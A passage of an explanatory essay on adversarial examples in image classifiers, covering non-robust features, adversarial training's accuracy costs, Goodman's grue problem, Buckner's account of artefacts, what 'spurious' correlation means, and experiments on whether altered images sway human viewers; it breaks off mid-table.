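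Averaging the cues leaves the mean at 0.1y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√1000, or about 0.032. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, the average has the right sign with probability

Φ(0.1 / 0.0316) = Φ(3.16) ≈ 99.9%

Now an attacker moves every cue by 0.2 against the label. This is a fifth of each cue's standard deviation, so the change to any one cue would be lost in its ordinary variation. But the mean of the average is now −0.1y, and its accuracy is

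Φ(−3.16) ≈ 0.1%

The task also has one strong cue, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The attacker cannot reverse it, because moving a value of +1 by 0.2 still leaves it positive. It might seem safer to use only this cue. By Bayes' rule, however, the log odds in favour of y = +1 are

2.94 × (strong cue) + 0.2 × (sum of the weak cues)

The sum of the weak cues is typically about 100 in the direction of the label, so they contribute about 20 to the log odds, compared with 2.94 from the strong cue. When the strong cue is wrong, the weak ones nearly always outweigh it. The full rule is wrong in about 3 of 10,000 cases, while the strong cue alone is wrong in 500. Without an attacker, dropping the weak cues would make the classifier less accurate.

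Under attack, the full rule is right only about 0.3% of the time, while the strong cue alone is still right 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their task with this strong cue, any rule that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under such an attack. More data would not help, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier is vulnerable.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is "not rational" for a classifier to respond to changes smaller than the precision of its inputs. An image file cannot record a change smaller than one of its 255 brightness steps, so a classifier has good reason to ignore such a change in one pixel. It has less reason to ignore slight changes in the same direction across thousands of pixels, just as a pollster can learn a lot from a thousand voters even though each one adds little.

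The best rule also depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the full rule's accuracy is about 0.9997(1 − q) + 0.0033q, which falls below 95% once q exceeds about 5%. Relying on the weak cues is therefore Bayes-optimal only where attacks are rare. Training only on unaltered examples gives a network no information about how common attacks will be.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

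A developer who expects attacks can include them in training. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary average loss with the average of

max L(x + d, y), over every change d within the perturbation budget

Here L is the loss, x the image and y its label. Nobody can check every possible change, so the program approximates the maximum by attacking the current network at each training step. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

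Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, which cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Later researchers replaced the single step with several smaller ones, which usually produces a more damaging change. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step requires another pass through the network.

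Training a classifier to resist these perturbations usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck. They capped the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, at 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is a little over two of the 255 steps each. With ordinary training, accuracy was 95.3% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, it was 90.8% on unaltered images and 70.9% under attack.

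Errors on unaltered images therefore nearly doubled, from 4.7% to 9.2%. By the same reasoning as in the artificial task, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 6% of the images. A company could reasonably skip it if nobody has reason to attack its product, but probably not if it sells a filter for banned images. Errors on attacked images may also do more harm than ordinary errors, which would make adversarial training worthwhile at a lower rate of attack. All such figures depend on the strength of the attack used in testing, and many defences have failed against stronger attacks.

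The loss of accuracy is often larger on harder tasks. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 63.9% for a version adversarially trained with a per-value budget of 4/255.

The trade-off is mathematically unavoidable in the artificial task, but it may not be for photographs, since people recognise cats accurately and hardly notice these changes. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples. As they added more, it gave lower ordinary accuracy than standard training.

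### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

If photographs resemble the artificial task, they should contain faint patterns that really do predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues set out to show this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

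E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

E[min over d of y × f(x + d)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. In the artificial task, each weak cue scores about 0.1 on the first measure and −0.1 after a shift of 0.2, so it is useful but not robust. The strong cue scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0.7 after the shift, so it is useful and robust.

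Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so Ilyas and colleagues predicted that removing the non-robust features from the training images would make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool.

To test this, they started with a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's internal features closely matched those of the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The adjusted image should contain the patterns the robust network used, and any other patterns in it should be unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on these images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

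| Training | Unaltered images | Attack with total change 0.25 | Attack with total change 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, even though the new network's training involved no attacks. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data.

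Later tests have weakened the result. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their attack could change every value by up to 8/255, for a total change of up to about 1.7, more than three times the largest in the original test. They also found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. The original experiment shows that the data matter, but its method of cleaning the data is far from complete.

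### Learning from labels that look wrong

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the faint patterns are useful. They took a CIFAR-10 image of, say, a cat, altered it slightly so that a standard network classified it as a deer, and labelled it "deer". They did this for the whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

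If the alterations merely exploited flaws in the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real deer. In one version, the researchers chose each new label at random, and the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, accuracy was 87.9%.

With random labels, however, the new network might still have learned from visible features, because an attack that pushes an image towards "deer" might also make those features very slightly more deer-like. So in a second version, every class received the label of the next one on the list, so that all the cats were labelled deer, all the deer were labelled dogs, and so on. A network that learned from these labels what cats look like would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The new network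 scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the animal photographs.

The network must have learned faint patterns associated with real deer from pictures that looked like cats. The result also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar patterns. Among five network designs tested, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

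The experiment also answers an objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose a feature adds how furry an animal looks to a fragile pattern unrelated to any label. The feature is useful only because of the fur, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the pattern. If real non-robust features were like this, the attack would have altered only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would have failed on ordinary photographs.

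On this account, many adversarial errors come from sound inferences by the Bayes-optimal test, because the classifier relies on patterns that improve accuracy on data like the training data, and an attacker then reverses them. The errors would pass the evidence test too, because an ordinary training set contains no attacked images to show that the patterns are unreliable. Accuracy figures do not settle the philosophical question of whether a pattern that people cannot see can justify a conclusion about a cat.

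Non-robust features don't always help, even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard network with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. On that 4.3%, blurring away fine detail gave the standard network the right answer 31.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine patterns had misled it, but it had got all of these photographs wrong before the blurring, so almost any change could only raise its score. A fallible cue will sometimes mislead even a sound learner, and fine patterns helped this network more often than they hurt it.

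### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack need not use patterns that really predict the label. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten others on the same task, then searched for a change that would make the first network give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. Predictive patterns should have affected all eleven networks, so this search tended to avoid them.

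With changes of at most 8/255 per value, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. It produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on images from the standard attack classified 23.7% of ordinary images correctly, but one trained on images from the new attack classified only 2.5% correctly. It had learned the visible features, so most of the time it labelled cats as deer.

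Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in the data. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with some noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule based on brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of their labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

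These errors fail the Bayes-optimal test because the best rule uses brightness alone and would not change its answer. They also fail the evidence test, since about nine in ten training images supported the brightness rule. Errors from CIFAR-10 attacks that work on only one network are similarly hard to defend. If eleven networks learn from the same images and ten still recognise an altered cat, those images don't justify the eleventh network's answer of "deer".

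In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing flaws from networks would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They also saw Nakkiran's results as support for a link between transfer and useful features, since the examples that failed to transfer also failed to teach a new network anything about ordinary images.

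The two sides therefore agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist, which leaves the question of how common each is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four extra copies of each network from different random starting values. They counted an alteration as using features of the data if it also substantially changed the copies' predictions, and as an adversarial bug if it affected only the original network. Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used features.

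Bugs were also easy to undo. Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the altered images, using transformations from the network's training. About 86% of the images made by an attack like Nakkiran's returned to their original class, while 95% of those made by a standard attack kept the false class. Adversarial training protected networks from bugs, and attackers needed perturbation budgets of around 32/255 on CIFAR-10 to manipulate a robust network's useful features.

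The inference behind adversarial errors can't be judged the same way in every case, but a researcher can test individual cases by checking whether the same alteration fools several independently trained networks. If it does, it is more likely to have reversed real evidence, whereas an alteration that fools only one network more likely exploited a quirk of that network. The test is imperfect because networks with the same design and training method may share the same flaws.

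*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests how such flaws could be shared. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. In the paper's comparison, attacks on a non-robust model activated many overlapping features at once, and the overlap was about twice as large as in a robust model. If this is the main cause, the network responds to features that are not in the image, and its error is a by-product of limited storage. The comparison doesn't show whether reducing the overlap makes a network robust or is a side effect of adversarial training.

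### Patterns that other kinds of learning ignore

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. The earlier experiments had only trained networks to predict labels. The team reasoned that if a pattern reveals something important about an object, it should also help networks that learn from images in other ways.

The researchers tried three training methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise. The researchers used each method to train networks on images made to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features and divided its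 accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on natural images.

On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the natural accuracy with every method tested, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the worst-case figures were 67% for robust features and 13% for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

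Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their results better support the claim that these features are tied to one way of learning than the claim that they are shortcuts. Learning a pattern too faint to affect the picture does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly. The relabelling experiment showed that such patterns predict labels on new photographs, and the 2023 results do not contradict this.

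They do limit what we can say the network inferred. It may have had good reason to conclude that people would label the picture "deer" without having learned much about deer. The pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital were similar, except that they failed when the hospital changed. The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 kept working on new photographs from the same collection, but this doesn't show how well they work on photographs collected in a different way.

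### Confident answers to images of nothing

The feature account works best for images close to real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how networks respond to the rest of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. For each class, they studied the region containing every image that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%.

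They sampled this region by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident that it saw, for example, a cat. Then they measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. If λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j, their main measure is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

A set of images that varies equally in k directions, and not at all in the others, scores exactly k. The region for a standard network that was 94.8% accurate on ordinary images scored about 3,060 out of 3,072, while natural photographs of a class scored about 10. A different measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network's region and about 20 for the photographs.

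The same gap appeared with larger images. On ImageNet, the region for a class had more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, had equally large regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. The images in these regions looked like noise.

This suggests that not every adversarial error is a sound inference. In the relabelling experiment, the evidence for "deer" was a pattern that real photographs of deer share. But no photograph in the training set resembles noise, so nothing in the data justified the network's being over 90% sure that a noisy image shows a cat. Even a learner limited to ten classes could have given each a probability of 10%.

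The search may have put faint cat patterns into the noise, as a defender of the feature account could reply, but such patterns are evidence of a cat only in a picture that shows one of the ten classes. A learner that took account of the whole image would have detected that it looked like none of them, so a competent learner would not be justified in such confidence. The Bayes-optimal test cannot settle whether the confidence is justified, because it covers only images that occur in the data.

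Salvatore and colleagues propose that the size of these regions is the fundamental cause of adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to it. They compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, which were farther from random images. They argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole region shrinks.

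Part of this pattern may come from the method. Random noise already varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a short move is enough to make a network confident, the final images will keep most of that variation and score close to 3,072. The high score would then mostly reflect how close confident "cat" images are to noisy ones. It doesn't mean that the region fills most of the space. The regions for all ten classes couldn't each do so, because no image can have a probability above 90% for two classes. The comparison of 18 networks is also a correlation, so it cannot show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

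Even the most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions on average, far more than the 10 for natural photographs. But a few classes came closer. In one network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, the region for deer had about 80 dimensions, and the search that started from noise produced a recognisable deer.

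## Whether a pattern people cannot see justifies an inference

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the faint patterns that adversarial attacks reverse also predict labels on new photographs. Whether a network is justified in relying on these patterns is a separate question. It is closely related to an older philosophical debate about which of the many patterns in past observations we may extend to new cases.

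### Green, grue and the limits of evidence

A piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man there is one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what makes the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the example he used to show how hard the question is.

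Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Now define a new word, "grue", with a date in the future, say the start of 2030:

An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. For all emeralds to be grue, those first examined from 2030 onwards would have to be blue, but no emerald would have to change colour. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations but lead to incompatible predictions about the first new emerald examined in 2030.

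More emeralds won't help. Both hypotheses predict that any emerald examined before 2030 will look green, so by Bayes' rule

odds after the evidence = odds before × (1 / 1)

Someone who starts out thinking "green" is a thousand times more likely than "grue" will still think that after seeing a million green emeralds. The preference for green must therefore come from something other than these observations.

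Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself make the word suspect. Suppose a language's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

This is a problem for the evidence test, under which a rule passes if the data could not have ruled it out. Nothing observed before 2030 could rule out grue, so it passes along with green. Position and shape both passed on the pictures of stars and moons for the same reason. An attacked photograph is like the first emerald of 2030, because two rules that agreed on nearly every earlier case now give different answers. The gemologist has to wait until 2030 for a case that decides between the rules,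 but the developer can produce such cases today by attacking the network.

### Entrenchment and an evolved sense of similarity

Goodman's own answer was that we extend "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in far more past predictions. If two hypotheses have equally good records, we should choose the one whose words are better entrenched. If neither has that advantage, we shouldn't extend either.

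As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Goodman's appeal to entrenchment describes how people choose their predicates and doesn't try to justify the choice. Goodman thought no deeper justification was available. The weakness is that a different history of language would have favoured different predictions, even though what people call emeralds has no effect on the stones. A faint pattern in the pixels has no name, so it is less entrenched than "has antlers", however well it identifies deer.

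W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, looked to biology instead. In his essay "Natural Kinds", quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he writes that our sense of similarity, to the extent that it helps us make simple predictions reasonably well, is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". On this view, green things look alike to us because grouping them helped our ancestors. Quine expected science to gradually replace this animal sense of similarity with standards drawn from its own theories.

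This explains why nobody finds grue natural, but it cannot rule grue out. An ancestor who sorted things by grue would have picked the same leaves and fruit as one who sorted by green, since the two differ only from 2030. To trust an evolved preference in 2030, we must already assume that what worked before will keep working. Evolved preferences are also a poor guide to matters that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. People may have evolved to recognise a deer by its outline, but there was no selection for knowing what matters in a chest X-ray.

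### Buckner's argument about artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that adversarial examples reopen the question Quine seemed to have closed. Buckner concludes from the relabelling experiment and the transfer of attacks between networks that non-robust features are not just accidents of one training set. This is right for many attacks, but not for Nakkiran's, which fooled only one network.

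People's inability to see these features is a weaker objection to relying on them than it seems. Quine argued that we can trust our sense of similarity because it has worked in practice. If a network's very different standard of similarity works better, the same reasoning favours the network's standard. Buckner's example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids settles into one of an enormous number of possible shapes. Networks predict the shape better than scientists' earlier, simpler models, and Buckner speculates that they do it with complicated patterns spread along the whole chain, much like the non-robust features of images. The drawback would be that these predictions, though accurate, give nobody a feeling of understanding.

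A useful pattern may not belong to the thing under study. People debating adversarial examples tend to sort patterns into signal and noise, and Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, which the method of observation helps to create. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the bright lights were, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the lights, and the flare was not in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees brought on a visual migraine. During that period it happened nowhere else, so the jagged shimmer, though not a feature of the forest, was a perfect sign of being there on a sunny day.

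In a more technical example from signal processing, engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is therefore an excellent guide to where the jump is, but reading the signal's height from it gives the wrong answer.

Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, or they could be real patterns that human senses miss. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. People need instruments to detect those contrasts, but that does not make them artefacts.

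The distinction also depends on purpose. Lens flares would be faults in a surveying photograph, but J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film, where one fan counted 721. Buckner therefore thinks scientists can neither accept nor dismiss non-robust features wholesale, and that they need a theory of which artefacts deep networks produce and why.

### How such a theory could sort the patterns

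Buckner proposes three ways to build one. The first is to classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. This worked for the faint checkerboards in early image generators' pictures, which researchers could reduce once they had traced them to the spacing of the network's filters. Buckner would also discard any feature that only adds a fragile, useless pattern to a robust, useful one, since the robust one alone predicts just as well.

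The second is triangulation, a method sociologists use when they don't fully trust any single survey technique. If very different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Later results are mixed. Attacks transfer between networks of different designs, but the 2023 experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues on networks trained without labels are some evidence that the pattern is an artefact of learning from labels. As Buckner anticipates, such results are hard to interpret because researchers can't be sure what to vary until they know which choices produce which features.

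The third is intervention. If biologists could alter one of the patterns in a protein to get the fold they wanted, the pattern would hardly be a mere artefact. Migraine medicine, by contrast, does not change the forest. Buckner concedes that requiring intervention everywhere might be too strict, and it clearly is too strict for diagnosis. A cough is evidence of pneumonia even though suppressing it does not cure the disease. A better check for a diagnostic sign is to change the disease and see whether the sign changes too. Successful treatment clears the haze from the lungs but does not change the hospital's metal token.

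Even a proven artefact can justify an inference. A viewer who sees lens flare has good reason to believe there was a bright light nearby, because bright lights normally cause it. Buckner mentions reports that Abrams added some of the flares by computer. Someone who inferred a lamp from one of those would be making much the same mistake as a network that labels an adversarially altered image of a cat "deer", because in both cases somebody has forged a usually reliable sign. So the justification depends on whether the link between sign and label holds in the conditions at hand and on having some reason to think it does, not on whether people can see the sign.

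Buckner goes too far in suggesting that adversarial images usually have no true answer because people make them only to separate human verdicts from a network's. That is a fair description of the noise images that networks confidently call cats, but a slightly altered photograph of a cat does have a true answer, because there was a cat in front of the camera.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. The correlation between high tides and bright nights is spurious in this sense because the moon causes both, but someone could still use the brightness of the night to help predict the tides. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition because they can rarely identify causes from their data. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) studied what these researchers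 use instead.

Their search returned 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 that other papers often cited. Each of them read all 65 separately before they agreed on a set of categories. They found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious, and some papers used several:

- **Relevance.** The cue has nothing to do with the task. This depends on how someone defined the task. ImageNet has a photograph of an angler proudly holding a tench, a freshwater fish, and only the fish counts as relevant because "tench" is the only label.
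- **Generalisability.** The link does not hold on new data. No link holds on all conceivable data, so researchers have to choose which new data matter, and they rarely specify their choice.
- **Human-likeness.** A person doing the task would not use the cue. This assumes that psychologists know which cues people use and that people everywhere use the same ones, although some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.
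- **Harmfulness.** Relying on the cue hurts someone. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, so the link between the two is real, but a filter that uses it will also delete innocent posts about those groups.

Bell and Wang make a good case that "spurious" usually describes a mismatch between a correlation and what somebody expected of the model, although they do not report how common each reason for calling a correlation spurious is, and published papers may not show how researchers reason in the laboratory.

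### One hospital marker judged four ways

Bell and Wang ask the four questions about the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens, but do not answer them. A hypothetical use of such a detector shows how the answers differ. Two hospitals share a team of radiologists, and software decides the order in which the team reads 1,000 scans from each. At hospital A 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 1.2%, as in the Mount Sinai and NIH data. A faint shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without it.

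If the software combines the shadow with the hospital, which it recognises from the token, the probabilities of pneumonia are:

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 51% | 15% |
| Hospital B | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Every patient from A therefore goes ahead of every patient from B, including A's patients with no shadow. The token is spurious by the relevance criterion if the task is to find signs of disease in the lungs. It is not spurious by the generalisability criterion, provided the software serves only these two hospitals and their rates stay the same. Selling the software to a third hospital would make the token spurious by that criterion as well.

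The test of human-likeness gives mixed results. No radiologist would treat a piece of metal as a sign of pneumonia, but one who knew the two rates might well read A's scans first.

Using the token helps most of the sick patients but could endanger a few. Compared with software that ignores the hospital and puts all patients with a shadow first, it moves the 274 pneumonia patients at A with a shadow up from about 471st in the queue, on average, to 269th. The ten or so at B with a shadow drop from 471st to about 1,203rd. How harmful this is depends on whether the hospitals care more about the average wait or the longest one.

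### A standard of evidence or a preference

People who call an inference unreasonable because no person would make it are judging it by human-likeness, though sometimes they also have evidence against it. A radiologist who objects to the metal token knows what it is for, which the training data did not show, and so has good reason to expect errors at a third hospital. But the objection depends on that information, and a statistician who had never seen an X-ray could make it just as well after learning what the tokens were for.

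People's inability to see a pattern is not, by itself, a reason to reject an inference from it. It is a fact about human eyesight, which deserves no special trust as a guide to X-rays or proteins. Eyesight deserves somewhat more trust with animals and everyday objects, which people have long experience of recognising in many different conditions. Even there, that experience is a reason to trust outlines, but it is little evidence about patterns nobody could see.

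The labels can make human judgement look more authoritative than it is. When a photograph shows a cat and a network answers "deer", viewers can tell that the answer is wrong. But the network may still have had good evidence for it, since good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. With pneumonia, even the right answer doesn't depend on what viewers think, because a patient can have the disease when every radiologist who reads the scan misses it.

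In most cases, then, the complaint that a person would not have reasoned this way expresses what users want from a model, and they often have good reasons for wanting it. A doctor who learns that a score came from haze in the left lung can look at the lung and disagree, but nobody can check a pattern spread invisibly over 150,000 pixel values. A model that relies on such a pattern could also fail without its users noticing. A hospital can reasonably insist on cues its staff can inspect, and a developer who promised those cues but supplied a model that used others would be at fault even if all its inferences were sound.

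Requiring this could also make a model less accurate. If discouraging reliance on faint patterns reduced a diagnostic model's accuracy as much as adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's, the hospital would have to decide whether scores its doctors can check are worth four or five more wrong answers in every hundred.

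## How people respond to adversarial images

A network's mistake on an altered photograph is easier to excuse if careful people misread the photograph in the same way. The reasonable-person test works this way, and some legal proposals also compare AI with human error rates. People have usually assumed that the network would do worse in this comparison, because a viewer still sees a cat in an image that the network labels a deer. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by showing altered images to people.

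The results of studies on how people respond to adversarial images are easy to overstate. The patterns that mislead a network might shift people's judgements slightly without fooling them nearly as badly. Even an attack that fools both would not show that people and networks have the same boundary between two categories, such as lions and golden retrievers.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

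An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it, but nobody can do this for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore relied on the fact that attacks that fool some networks often fool others. They altered photographs until ten networks all got them wrong, hoping that people would too. To make this more likely, they had some of the networks blur the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does. They allowed changes of up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, large enough for people to see.

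The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt their processing of it. They then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Depending on the session, the choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped alteration was just as strong but no longer matched the picture, and it hardly ever changed a network's answer.

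For cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the controls. For spiders and snakes, 16 of 24 people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the controls, as were 23 of 32 for vegetables.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the effect for what appear to be the same data. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on attacked pictures than on controls (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by the standard deviation, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect. The attack had a far larger effect on two networks that were not used to design it. They classified at least 85% of the control pictures correctly, but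 at most 17% of the attacked ones.

The alterations might have just made the animals harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane to make a network classify it as a dog, then ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. Poor visibility alone wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other, so this is better evidence that the alterations carried information about the target.

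People given unlimited time usually recognised the attacked pictures correctly, but the attacks still had some effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit, and found error rates of 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls (d = 0.45). They concede that changes this large may work partly by hiding details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

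### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a member of some category. Each of the three experiments had between 389 and 396 participants.

In one experiment, both pictures showed the same kind of thing, such as a cat, and the researchers had altered one to look more like a cat to a neural network and the other to look less like one. People chose the first 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But the alterations might just have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. So in another experiment the researchers used a photograph of something else, such as an omelette, and compared an alteration towards "cat" with a mirror image of the same alteration.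 People chose the picture with the unmirrored alteration 5 to 7 points more often than chance.

People might still have picked whichever picture looked more distorted. In the last of the three experiments, the researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked about cats in some blocks of trials and trucks in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would be right about one category and wrong about the other, and would score 50% overall. People again scored 5 to 7 percentage points above 50%.

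With changes of only two steps, participants in that experiment gave the answer the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but tiny, with a Cohen's d of 0.18. If participants' scores followed a bell curve, only about 57% of them would choose the attack's answer more than half the time. Inattention can't explain much of the gap between people and the network, because even if half the answers were blind guesses, the other half would have favoured the attack only 54% of the time.

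Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people a single altered picture and asked what it was, the participants made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps.

These experiments show that some of the patterns that sway networks also slightly sway people. They don't show that people and networks share an error, because neither omelette is a cat, so neither answer is wrong. The result is more relevant to the dispute over whether faint patterns are artefacts of how networks learn. Buckner proposed trusting a pattern more if very different methods detect it, and human vision differs from these networks in that it did not develop by training on ImageNet labels. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to statistical regularities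 in natural images that affect both people and networks. But the overlap is limited. Across the three experiments, the correlation between how strongly an image swayed people and how strongly it swayed a network was between 0.13 and 0.29.

### Guessing the machine's answer

A larger overlap appeared when researchers asked people to predict how a network would label a picture. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first experiment, people saw one such picture, the network's label for it and a label taken at random from another picture. They picked the network's label 74% of the time.

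Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants scored above chance, which made the agreement look close to universal. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table gives both figures for five of the experiments.

| What people chose between | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
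|---|---|---|---|
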